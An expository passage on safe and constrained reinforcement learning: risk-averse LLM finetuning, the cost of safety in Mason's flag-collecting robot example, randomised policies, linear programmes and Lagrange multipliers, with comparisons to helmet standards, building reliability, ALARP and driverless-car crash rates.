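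The method guarantees that it will rarely return a model whose true average cost is too high. This guarantee does not limit the probability of a harmful answer. A model that gave answers with costs of −10 and 5 in equal numbers would easily pass the same test, because its average cost is −2.5.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on CVaR because good outputs can offset toxic ones in an average. That method fixes α during training. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. It performed about as well as models trained separately for each value of α. Building α into some of the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it in the prompt.

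*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, and lets the designer give some quantiles more weight. The share of safe answers was 55% before safety training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after a version of the new method weighted like CVaR. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, but its cost in the tail was much lower. Ranking the two by average cost would therefore have favoured Safe RLHF.

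The cost model that guided training also classified the answers as safe or unsafe, which weakens the result. The evidence from a separate set of harmful prompts with an independent judge is also weak. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Weighting all quantiles equally gave 92% safe answers, and concentrating on a single quantile gave 88%, so not every way of looking beyond the average helped.

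Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit a frequency directly. They consider a model that has already had safety training and is then trained on a new task, which can undo some of the earlier work. For each of *n* safety examples, they measure the drop Δ*ᵢ* in the log-probability of the approved answer, and require that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

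The sum counts the examples that worsened by more than τ. In the main experiments τ was 0.1 and α was 0.05, so at most 5% of the approved answers could become more than about 10% less likely.

A count that jumps from 0 to 1 gives training no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace each jump with a ramp that is never below it. With their settings, the ramp is max(10Δ*ᵢ*, 0), and the average of max(Δ*ᵢ*, 0) must be at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, a budget on the average of a cost that cannot go below zero guarantees the limit on the frequency, but it is stricter than necessary. The guarantee assumes exact calculations over all the safety examples, whereas training uses estimates from small batches.

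They tested the method by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify the sentiment of reviews, with half of the new training data made harmful. Ordinary training raised the share of harmful answers to harmful prompts from 35% to 55%, while their method kept it at 34%. About a third of those answers were still harmful because the constraint only limits how much worse the model gets during training, and the model was already unsafe at the start.

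## Optimality within safety boundaries and what safety costs

A cautious robot collects fewer flags than a reckless one. Part of the difference may come from the owners' safety requirement, and part from shortcomings in the method that produced the cautious policy. Mason's definition of optimality separates the two because it compares a safe policy with the best safe policy instead of the best policy overall.

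Let *V*^π be the expected return of policy π from the start of a run, *V*\* the highest expected return of any policy, and *V*\*<sub>safe</sub> the highest expected return of any policy that meets the safety requirement. Ordinary suboptimality is *V*\* − *V*^π, and Mason's version is *V*\*<sub>safe</sub> − *V*^π. The ordinary gap therefore has two parts:

$$V^{*} - V^{\pi} = \underbrace{\left(V^{*} - V^{*}_{\text{safe}}\right)}_{\text{cost of safety}} + \underbrace{\left(V^{*}_{\text{safe}} - V^{\pi}\right)}_{\text{avoidable loss}}$$

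The cost of safety depends on the problem and the safety requirement, and no learning algorithm can reduce it. It is never negative, because *V*\* is the highest return over all policies, including the safe ones. It is zero if a policy with the highest return already meets the requirement. For example, the can-collecting robot might be required never to risk a flat battery. If searching on a low charge drains the battery so often that the best policy is to recharge anyway, this requirement does not lower the best achievable return.

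The avoidable loss of a safe policy is never negative either. An unsafe policy can have a negative avoidable loss, because a reckless robot may collect more reward than any safe one, so the split is informative only for policies that meet the safety requirement. If no policy meets it, *V*\*<sub>safe</sub> does not exist and neither part of the split is defined.

Theorists measure learning algorithms against the same benchmark. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds up, over all training episodes, the gap between the best policy within a cost budget and the policy used in each episode. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the gap for a policy learned from recorded data. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as much data. The benchmark policy in *LexiSafe*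 must also stay close to the policy that gathered the data, so the bound leaves out any extra reward that a very different safe policy might earn.

### What each flag route earns

Mason's simplified model gives 1 point for each flag and for the goal, with no penalty for capture. The robot should fetch flag D first, because RoomD has no camera. For a robot that then visits only RoomB, the expected reward is

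$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 = 2.8525$$

The first term is for flag D, the second is for flag B if the robot gets past the camera on the way in, and the third is for the goal if it also gets out again. Leaving flag D until the way back would lower the total to 2.755, because a robot captured in RoomB would then miss that flag too.

RoomE holds two flags behind one camera, which makes it the most rewarding room. A robot that takes flag D and then visits RoomC and RoomE can expect

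$$1 + 0.95 + 2(0.95 \times 0.93) + 0.95^2 \times 0.93^2 \approx 4.50$$

Mason published rewards for the three policies he selected, which he labelled A, B and C. These sums reproduce them, and the same arithmetic gives the other routes:

| Rooms visited after RoomD, in order | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| RoomB (policy A) | 0.90 | 2.85 |
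| RoomB, RoomC (policy B) | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| RoomC, RoomE (policy C) | 0.78 | 4.50 |
| RoomC, RoomE, RoomB | 0.70 | 5.16 |
| RoomC, RoomE, RoomB, RoomA | 0.62 | 5.74 |

Without a safety requirement, the robot should collect every flag, for an expected score of 5.74 points. If it must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.75, policy C is the best single route, and the requirement lowers the expected score by about 1.25 points. Forbidding capture lowers the score by 3.74 points, from 5.74 to exactly 2, which is too few for the owners.

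### Choosing a route by lot

Policy C reaches the goal with a probability of 0.78, slightly more than the owners ask for. Adding RoomB would bring in another flag but lower the probability to 0.70. The robot can use up the slack by choosing at random. When it is back in HallB with flags C, D, E and F, it can visit RoomB with a probability of 0.402 and otherwise go straight home:

$$0.598 \times 0.7806 + 0.402 \times 0.7045 \approx 0.75$$

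This policy meets the requirement exactly and earns about 4.76 points, more than any single safe route. The best policy in a constrained problem may therefore have to be randomised. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) makes the same point about runs of fixed length. An unconstrained MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards always has a best policy that is deterministic.

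If policies can choose actions at random, the cost of safety falls from 1.25 to 0.98, and policy C has an avoidable loss of 0.27. Mason considered only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and among those policy C has no avoidable loss. Both calculations are correct, but a stated cost of safety means little unless it is clear which policies were compared.

Whether the owners should accept a route drawn by lot depends on whether the 0.75 requirement applies before or after the draw. An owner who sends out a hundred robots cares about how many come back, and with the lot, 75 return on average. An owner with one robot might draw the lot before the mission, find that the route includes RoomB, and object that the chance of success is now only 0.70. If the requirement has to hold after the draw, policy C is the best choice.

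Drawing lots also affects the choice between safety and reward more generally. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the robot can't draw lots, policies A, B and C are all on the front. Now suppose it takes flag D and then draws a lot in RoomD to decide whether to leave at once or follow policy C. If it follows policy C 44% of the time, it reaches the goal as often as it would under policy A and earns 3.11 points instead of 2.85. If it follows policy C 85% of the time, it reaches the goal as often as it would under policy B and earns 4.11 points instead of 3.62. Policies A and B are then dominated, so they are no longer on the front.

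| Required probability of reaching the goal | Reward of best single route | Reward of best lot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.85 | 3.14 |
| 0.80 | 3.62 | 4.28 |
| 0.75 | 4.50 | 4.76 |
| 0.70 | 5.16 | 5.19 |
| 0.62 | 5.74 | 5.74 |

On a graph of reward against the required probability, the single routes form a staircase. Choosing randomly between two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them, which fills in the steps. The resulting curve is concave, so each equal increase in the required probability reduces the reward by at least as much as the one before.

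### Finding the best policy with a linear programme

Six routes are easy to compare by hand, but Mason's simplified model allows far too many policies to check one by one, even without drawing lots. Linear programming can find the best policy without listing them all. It maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them, and standard software does this efficiently.

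The obvious unknowns would be the probabilities of each action in each state. They don't work, because the chance of reaching the goal involves products of them. The solution, which *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) credits to work by Altman in 1999, is to use visit frequencies instead. For a run that ends, let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times that the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The programme is then

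$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every non-final state } s'$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(\text{goal} \mid s,a) \ge 0.75$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for the action, *T* gives the transition probabilities, and μ(*s*′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The first constraint requires that the robot leave each state as often as it enters it. The second is the owners' requirement. Because a mission can reach the goal at most once, the expected number of arrivals equals the probability of arriving. In a discounted problem, γ multiplies each *T* in the first constraint.

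The best policy follows from the solution by division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

For the robot in HallB with flags C, D, E and F, the solution has a frequency of 0.314 for going to RoomB and 0.467 for going home. Dividing 0.314 by the total, 0.781, gives the probability of 0.402 used above. If the total for a state is zero, the robot never reaches that state, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) allows any rule fixed in advance there.

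The solution needs very little randomization. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that, with *M* constraints on discounted totals, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a deterministic policy. The robot's problem isn't discounted, but it follows the same pattern. Only one constraint affects the result, and the robot needs to choose randomly between two actions in only one state.

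The robot could equally well choose one fixed route at random at the start and then follow it. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when a policy that randomises along the way can be "split" this way into a mixture of simpler policies. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gives a linear programme that finds such mixtures directly.

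A linear programme would have suited Mason's simplified model. The model has 448 states with at most four actions in each, so the programme would have fewer than 1,800 unknowns. His random search took 45 minutes to check 10,000 policies and was not guaranteed to find the best. It found policy C, the best single route above 0.75, but could not have found a policy that chooses between routes by lot. The linear programme requires the transition probabilities, but so did his search.

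### The price of a tighter threshold

Every constraint in a linear programme has a multiplier, which gives the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as the constraint tightens. At a required probability of 0.75, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = \frac{5.163 - 4.498}{0.7806 - 0.7045} \approx 8.74$$

Raising the requirement from 0.75 to 0.76 therefore lowers the best achievable return by about 0.087 points. Above 0.78, where the best strategy chooses at random between policy C and the route without cameras, each percentage point lowers the return by 0.114 points. Below 0.62, raising the requirement doesn't lower the return, because even the robot that collects every flag meets it. Chen and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard a constraint is to satisfy.

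The owners can use this price to decide between a requirement of 0.75 and one of 0.80. The extra five percentage points would lose them about 0.49 points. The total cost of safety, which is 0.98 points at 0.75, is useful mainly if they are considering dropping the requirement, and they may have no intention of doing that.

The multiplier also leads to a method for learning agents that have no model. Instead of imposing the constraint, the designer adds it to the objective with weight λ:

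$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi} + \lambda\big(\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{goal}) - 0.75\big)$$

The algorithm adjusts λ during training. With a cost *C* and a budget κ, for example, Yang and colleagues use the standard update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu(\hat{C} - \kappa)\}$$

where *Ĉ* is the current estimate of the expected cost and ν is a step size. The weight rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

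In the flag problem, this process may never settle. When λ is below 8.74, the best route includes RoomB and reaches the goal with a probability of 0.70, which is too low, so λ rises. Once λ passes 8.74, policy C is best, and its probability of 0.78 is higher than necessary, so λ falls again. If the agent learns quickly enough to follow these changes, it will use the route with RoomB about 40% of the time. The requirement then holds on average over training, but the final policy may be the unsafe one, depending on when training stops. Yu and colleagues note that such oscillation has been seen in practice, so they require every episode's policy to stay within budget.

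### When a penalty can replace a constraint

For a fixed λ, the weighted objective is an ordinary reward. If every mission ends either at the goal or in capture, adding λ points for reaching the goal has the same effect on the choice of policy as subtracting λ points for capture. The best route depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty for capture | Best route after RoomD | Probability of reaching the goal |
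|---|---|---|
| Below 7.08 | RoomC, RoomE, RoomB, RoomA | 0.62 |
| 7.08 to 8.74 | RoomC, RoomE, RoomB | 0.70 |
| 8.74 to 11.38 | RoomC, RoomE | 0.78 |
| Above 11.38 | None | 1.00 |

A penalty of 10 would therefore make policy C optimal without any constraint. In his learning runs, Mason set the penalty at 1, which is far too small to keep the robot out of any room. He suggested that ordinary learning might satisfy the owners after an excessive number of episodes. But if discounting barely changes the best route, more learning would make the robot less likely to satisfy them, because once fully trained it would fetch every flag and return from only 62% of its missions.

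But no fixed penalty can reliably produce the best safe policy. At a penalty of exactly 8.74, policy C, the route that adds RoomB, and every lot between them are equally good, so the penalty doesn't favor the lot that meets the requirement. No penalty can produce policy A or policy B either, because some lot always scores better. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, which adjusts the weight on risk step by step, has the same limitation. With a risk threshold of 0.25, it would stop at policy C and collect 0.27 points less than the threshold allows.

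Chen and colleagues warn that a fixed weight generally doesn't give the same solution as a constraint, except in convex problems. The flag problem is convex when the agent can choose between routes at random, so the right weight gives the right reward, though it doesn't single out the right policy. If the designer considers only single routes, the reward is wrong too, because the weighted problem gives 4.76 while the best single safe route earns 4.50. Altman proves that, under suitable conditions, constrained MDPs with total costs have no such gap when randomised policies are allowed.

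A penalty is therefore a good substitute for a constraint if the designer can accept one of the few policies that penalties can select, and either knows the right penalty size or has the resources to search for it. It is also the natural choice when what matters is how much each violation costs. If a captured robot costs its owners the equivalent of 9 flags, they should subtract 9 points for each capture and drop the threshold. The robot would then follow policy C because that policy maximises their profit.

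Another option is to rank the objectives instead of weighting them. *LexiSafe* first trains the policy to minimize expected cost and then to earn reward within a cost budget. Ranking alone would keep the robot away from all the cameras, since no number of flags could make up for the smallest risk. The budget in the second stage prevents this, but the algorithm enforces the budget with a multiplier, which again weights cost against reward.

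### Why a good plan may look wrong halfway through

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle that an optimal policy remains optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Q-learning uses this principle at every step by taking the value of the best action in the next state. Yu and colleagues state that the principle does not hold for constrained MDPs, so methods that work backwards from the end of a run can't be applied directly.

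Replanning during a mission can make the robot miss its safety requirement. When it gets back to HallB with flags C, D, E and F, the best plan sends it to RoomB with a probability of 0.402. If it instead replans at this point with the same requirement of 0.75, the cameras it has already passed no longer count as risks. It then has a 0.80 chance of reaching the goal even if it visits both RoomB and RoomA, so it decides to fetch both flags. A robot that always replans this way ends up collecting every flag, and it reaches the goal in only 62% of missions, although each decision met the requirement when the robot made it.

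Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that even a unique optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle. His example is an MDP with limits on expected visit frequencies and separate groups of states that the process can enter but never leave. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that any problem of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states has this structure. "Captured" and "at the goal" are two such groups.

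Haviv adds that the difficulty disappears if the limits apply to each run instead of the average. This doesn't help the robot's owners, because a single mission either ends in capture or doesn't, so a per-run limit on capture would have to forbid it entirely.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) preserves a form of the principle by changing the constraint at later states. The robot has a 0.7806 chance of getting back to HallB with those four flags, so from there it needs a probability of

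$$\frac{0.75}{0.7806} \approx 0.961$$

Replanning with this stricter requirement gives the original lot again. Keeping a running account of risk, as Goodall and Belardinelli do, results in the same correction because the robot has a risk budget of 0.039 left at this point.

Using the multiplier avoids the problem in another way. For a fixed λ the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so Bellman's principle holds. With 8.74 extra points for reaching the goal, going home from HallB is worth 9.74 points. Visiting RoomB first is worth 0.95 + 0.9025 × 9.74, which is also 9.74, so the robot has no reason either to change its plan or to keep to it.

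### How Mason's learner found its routes

Mason's method, assured reinforcement learning, works in two stages because the full problem is too large to verify quickly and is not fully known to the agent.

In the first stage, a search program proposes policies for the simplified model, and PRISM tests each against the owners' requirements. The program discards policies that fail and those that another safe policy Pareto-dominates. A person then chooses from the remaining policies, which form the Pareto front. Of 10,000 random policies, PRISM found 14 with different combinations of risk and reward that met both requirements. The first was the 47th policy tested, after 12.8 seconds, and the last was the 1,762nd, after eight minutes.

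In the second stage, the program turns the chosen policy into restrictions on the robot's individual steps. For example, if the policy never enters RoomA, the robot may not step north from the square just below RoomA's doorway. Within these limits, the robot learns as usual. It still has to discover where the flags are in each room and which part of each doorway is best hidden from the camera.

| Training | Episodes | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward |
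|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 20 million | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| Policy A | 100,000 | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| Policy B | 100,000 | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| Policy C | 100,000 | 0.78 | 4.50 |

With policy C, the robot was safer and earned more reward than the unrestricted robot, after 200 times fewer episodes. This is consistent with the result that safety never has a negative cost, because that result compares the best policies and the unrestricted robot was far from its best. It could have earned 5.74 points but lost 1.73 of them through incomplete learning, while policy C gave up only 1.25.

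Mason explained why the unrestricted robot learned so slowly. The best and worst parts of a doorway differ in risk by only 10 to 14 percentage points, so the robot must cross many times to tell them apart. Each new flag puts it in a new set of states, where it must relearn the same doorways. It seldom practises the crossings late in a mission, because a camera has often caught it by then. Even training for more than a billion episodes did not produce a better policy. The restrictions helped because they fixed a single order of rooms, which left the robot with only a few doorways to learn and one set of flags at each.

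The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor. The restricted robots benefited from a correct map of the building and the lowest capture risk at every door, which the unrestricted robot did not have. Mason also gave the unrestricted robot a random-action probability of 0.8, whereas the restricted robots started at 0.6 and reduced it to zero. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the map or the exploration settings, and any other hint about a good route might have sped up learning as much as a safety restriction did.

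He also tried two existing safe methods on the flag problem. Heger's worst-case version of Q-learning sent the robot straight to the goal in all five experiments, because the algorithm assumes that the robot will be caught before it reaches any flag that requires a detour. The robot earned 1 point and skipped even flag D, which would have added another point with no risk of capture.

The other method is a risk-sensitive form of Q-learning. It multiplies good surprises by 1 − *k* and bad surprises by 1 + *k*, so a higher *k* makes the agent more cautious:

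| Method | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward | Best reward at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Q-learning | 0.72 | 4.01 | 5.03 |
| Risk-sensitive, *k* = 0.2 | 0.80 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Risk-sensitive, *k* = 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.70 | 3.37 |
| Risk-sensitive, *k* = 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Worst-case | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 3.11 |
| Policy B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 4.11 |
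| Policy C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The last column gives the points the best lot scores at the same probability of reaching the goal. This comparison is fairer to cautious policies than the avoidable loss alone. Policy A has an avoidable loss of 1.91 points, measured against the 4.76 available at the owners' threshold. Most of that is given up for a higher chance of getting the robot back, which the owners also want, and only 0.26 points are lost without any benefit.

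Risk-sensitive learning found policies that met both requirements. Mason's main criticisms were that it needed as many episodes as ordinary learning and that nobody could tell beforehand which *k* would work. With *k* = 0.1, the robot reached the goal in only 73% of missions, and with *k* = 0.8, it earned exactly 2 points, too few to meet the requirement.

### The hand-washing system

Mason's hand-washing system must call the caregiver with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 per wash. It earns 500 points when the task is finished and loses 1 for each spoken prompt and 300 for calling the caregiver. Mason also wanted few prompts, because they can distress the person with dementia.

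| Training | Probability of calling the caregiver | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.0004 | 8.31 |
| Policy A | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| Policy B | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| Policy C | 0.18 | 1.38 |

The unrestricted system learned to prompt constantly and almost never call, which is sensible under this reward function but violates the requirement. All the restricted versions met it. PRISM had predicted a probability of 0.17 for policy C, and Mason attributed the small difference to incomplete learning.

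In this study, the safety requirement lowers the training reward. Under policy A, calls deduct an average of 24 points per wash, but the system loses about 6 fewer points on prompts. The net loss is therefore at most about 18 points if discounting is ignored, and it may be smaller because a better safe policy may exist. The restrictions also slowed learning. The unrestricted system needed a million episodes, while Mason trained the restricted ones for up to 100 million, because they were often forbidden to give a prompt and so had fewer chances to learn which voice style worked best.

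## Crash helmets and other safety equipment as a comparison

Mason used a motorcycle helmet to explain why a safe policy often earns less than an unsafe one. If the manufacturer's only goal is to minimize cost, the optimal helmet is just thick enough to keep its shape, but it does little to protect the rider's head. Protecting the rider takes more material, and Mason treats the extra expense as optimality the manufacturer gives up for safety.

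### How thick a helmet has to be

A helmet protects mainly by giving the head more distance in which to stop. If a head moving at speed *v* slows down at a constant rate over a distance *d*, its deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

An older version of UNECE's *Regulation No. 22*, the United Nations rule for helmets, requires laboratories to drop a helmet with a metal head inside it so that it hits a steel anvil at 7.5 metres per second, roughly the speed of a fall from 2.9 metres. If the head stops over a distance of 15 mm, it decelerates at about 190 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it stops over 30 mm, it decelerates at about 96 g. A bare shell that gives way by only 3 mm would stop the head at more than 950 g.

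The legal limit in the United States is 400 g, at impact speeds of about 6 m/s on a flat anvil (NHTSA's *Standard No. 218; Motorcycle helmets* (2021)). The Snell Foundation, a non-profit organisation that certifies helmets for manufacturers who volunteer them, is stricter. The Snell Foundation's *2025R Standard for Protective Headgear* (2024) sets a limit of 275 g at 8.2 m/s, or 257 g for the largest head size. It also limits the head injury criterion (HIC), which takes account of how long the deceleration lasts. For a constant deceleration of *A*, measured in g, over *t* seconds,

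$$\mathrm{HIC} = A^{2.5}\,t$$

The current UN rule, version 22.06, came into force on 3 January 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R22*. The table takes its test speeds from RideApart's *ECE 22.06 Explained* and its limits from Ultimate Motorcycling's *ECE 22.06 Motorcycle Helmet Performance Standards Set for 2023*. The last column gives the stopping distance that just passes if the deceleration is constant:

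| Test | Speed | Peak limit | HIC limit | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US legal minimum, flat anvil | 6.0 m/s | 400 g | None | 4.6 mm |
| UN 22.06, low energy | 6.0 m/s | 180 g | 1,300 | 11.1 mm |
| UN 22.06, standard | 7.5 m/s | 275 g | 2,400 | 13.4 mm |
| UN 22.06, high energy | 8.2 m/s | 275 g | 2,880 | 15.0 mm |
| Snell, flat anvil | 8.2 m/s | 275 g | 2,880 | 15.0 mm |

Wherever there is an HIC limit, it determines the minimum stopping distance. At 8.2 m/s, a constant deceleration of 275 g would stop the head in 12.5 mm, but the HIC would be about 3,800. To meet the HIC limit, the deceleration has to stay below 228 g, which takes 15 mm. Real liners must be thicker than this because the deceleration rises to a peak instead of staying constant, and the foam can't be crushed completely flat.

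### Where the comparison fits

A helmet designer looks for the cheapest helmet that passes the test, just as the robot's owners look for the most rewarding policy that gets the robot home often enough. The padding a helmet needs to pass the test is not waste, and Mason's measure of optimality similarly does not penalize a policy for reward it has to give up to be safe enough.

A helmet certificate also resembles a guarantee that holds "under certain circumstances". The Snell Foundation specifies the anvils and impact speeds, and its technicians test helmets that have been heated, chilled or soaked. They choose where to strike and are expected to look for weak points, much like the opponent in the game that a shield is built to win. The certificate guarantees little outside those conditions, and the Foundation says that no helmet can protect its wearer against all foreseeable accidents. It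 also recommends replacing helmets after five years, and a single crash can use up a helmet's protection without leaving visible damage.

A pass mark, like a risk threshold, doesn't distinguish among the designs that meet it. TRL's *Motorcycle Helmets Test and Assessment Protocol Prove Out Final Report* compared five helmets approved under the older UN rule and found that their performance varied widely. If a 15 mm liner is enough to pass, the extra 15 mm in a 30 mm liner counts as an avoidable expense, even though it halves the deceleration.

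### Where it does not fit

A helmet makes injuries less severe but doesn't make a crash less likely. Mason, by contrast, assumes that every violation is equally severe. TRL, a British transport research company, cites a European research project which concluded that helmets offering 24% more protection could move about 20% of casualties from the two most severe grades of injury to the next two.

The mismatch depends, however, on which event is considered undesirable. Suppose the event is a head deceleration above 275 g instead of a crash. By the formula above, a 15 mm stopping distance keeps deceleration within this limit for impacts up to 9.0 m/s, and 30 mm does so up to 12.7 m/s. If the impact speed exceeds 9.0 m/s in 20% of crashes and 12.7 m/s in 5%, doubling the stopping distance cuts the probability of a violation per crash from 0.20 to 0.05. The helmet now fits Mason's definition of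 risk, but decelerations of 280 g and 900 g still count the same under it.

The choice of event also matters because most real impacts are glancing, whereas *Regulation No. 22* and its rivals began by testing blows that stop the head in a straight line. One study of 56 reconstructed motorcycle accidents, cited in *The Protective Performance of Modern Motorcycle Helmets Under Oblique Impacts*, found that the head hit the surface at an average angle of 44°. Glancing blows make the head rotate, and the US legal standard doesn't test for rotation. The UN limit on rotational acceleration is 10,400 radians per second squared, according to Ultimate Motorcycling's *Helmet Safety Standards Update 2024* (2023). Yet *Impact Performance Comparison of Advanced Bicycle Helmets with Dedicated Rotation-Damping Systems* cites an estimate that 5,900 carries a 50% probability of concussion. A helmet can therefore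 pass the UN test and still leave its wearer with a concussion.

Thickness can also vary continuously, so a designer can aim for exactly the limit. Each additional millimetre reduces acceleration a little less than the one before: at 7.5 m/s, going from 15 to 30 mm reduces it by 96 g, and going from 30 to 45 mm by only another 32 g. The robot's routes are discrete, so it can reach an average risk between theirs only by choosing among them at random. A helmet maker couldn't get certified by mixing thin and thick helmets so that the average passed, because the Snell Foundation expects every sample to meet every requirement.

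Finally, adding material to a helmet doesn't always make people safer. The Snell Foundation warns that few people will wear an uncomfortable helmet, and that most will give up an ugly one even sooner. Past some thickness, an extra layer of foam may protect fewer people because more of them leave their helmets at home. Mason's example leaves out this effect. The robot's owners could lose a shield's protection in a similar way if they switched it off because it kept the robot away from too many flags.

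### Buildings and their failure probability

Structural engineering offers a closer counterpart, because engineers there limit a probability. A building fails if the load *S* on some part exceeds its strength *R*, and both are uncertain. The engineer chooses a design *x* to solve

$$\min_x \; \text{cost}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}\big(R(x) < S\big) \le p$$

If load and strength are independent and follow normal distributions, the probability of failure depends only on the reliability index, which is the average safety margin divided by its standard deviation:

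$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

EN 1990, the European standard that sets out the principles of structural design, gives a target reliability index of β = 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings such as homes and offices. This corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000.

Suppose the load on a beam averages 100 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 15, and the beam's strength has a standard deviation of 20. The margin then has a standard deviation of 25, so an average margin of 3.8 standard deviations requires an average strength of 100 + 3.8 × 25 = 195 kilonewtons. Halving the failure probability would require an average strength of 199 kilonewtons, an increase of about 2%. By comparison, halving the robot's risk from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers its best achievable reward by 27%, from 4.28 to 3.14 points. The beam needs only a little more strength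 because extreme loads quickly become rare under a normal distribution, whereas the robot has to give up a whole room to avoid the camera there.

EN 1990 states a period, which the robot's requirement lacks, and its target depends on how severe a failure would be. The 50-year target is 3.3 for farm buildings that people rarely enter and 4.3 for structures such as grandstands, where a collapse could kill many people. Those targets allow failure probabilities of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 120,000. An engineer can therefore treat every collapse of a given building as equally bad, as Mason does, and still set the threshold according to the consequences.

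The calculated probability doesn't predict how many buildings will fall down, because it leaves out gross human errors, such as a misread drawing, which cause many real failures. A verified policy has the same weakness if somebody has marked a camera in the wrong place on the map.

### How people choose an acceptable risk

Mason does not explain how the owners arrived at the figure of 0.75. In engineering, such figures are usually compromises. ASTM, an organisation that writes technical standards, describes a consensus to adopt a 275 g limit for bicycle helmets because it addresses concerns about "cost vs benefits" while still reducing the force on the head.

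British law makes the compromise more explicit. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the sacrifice needed to avert it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for almost any worker, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

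ALARP can require much more safety than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. If the capture of a robot is as bad for its owners as losing 9 flags, the ordinary comparison favours the route through RoomC and RoomE, because each further percentage point of safety would mean giving up 0.114 points to save only 0.09. If a sacrifice is "grossly disproportionate" only when it is at least twice the benefit, ALARP would require the owners to keep reducing the risk until the robot takes the route without cameras. The law protects people rather than robots, but the arithmetic would be the same.

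The result of this test changes with technology, because a risk that is lawful today becomes unlawful once somebody invents a cheap way to remove it. A "never" rule, such as a prohibition on capture, stays the same whatever camouflage costs.

The international standard ISO 26262 defines safety for road vehicles as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if society considers it morally unacceptable in its context. The definition accepts that some risk will remain, which suits a machine that shares the road with pedestrians, but it sets no numerical limit, so two engineers can agree on a car's failure probability and still disagree about whether the car is safe. Under Mason's definition, they could disagree only about the facts and the list of events.

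### Driverless cars and human drivers

Comparing a machine with the people who now do its job does supply a number. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
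| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first rate amounts to about 180 injury crashes, including those that other people caused, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The cars are much safer than human drivers, though they fail a standard that requires them never to be in an injury crash. Keeping them off the road until they met that standard would have meant about 840 more injury crashes if people had driven the same miles.

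The size of the advantage depends partly on the benchmark. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The company also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive and excludes freeways from the human figures. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026)). In Austin, though, the cars had a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's more recent figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a different period and a narrower class of crash. The evidence points to a large overall reduction, but its size in any one city is less certain.

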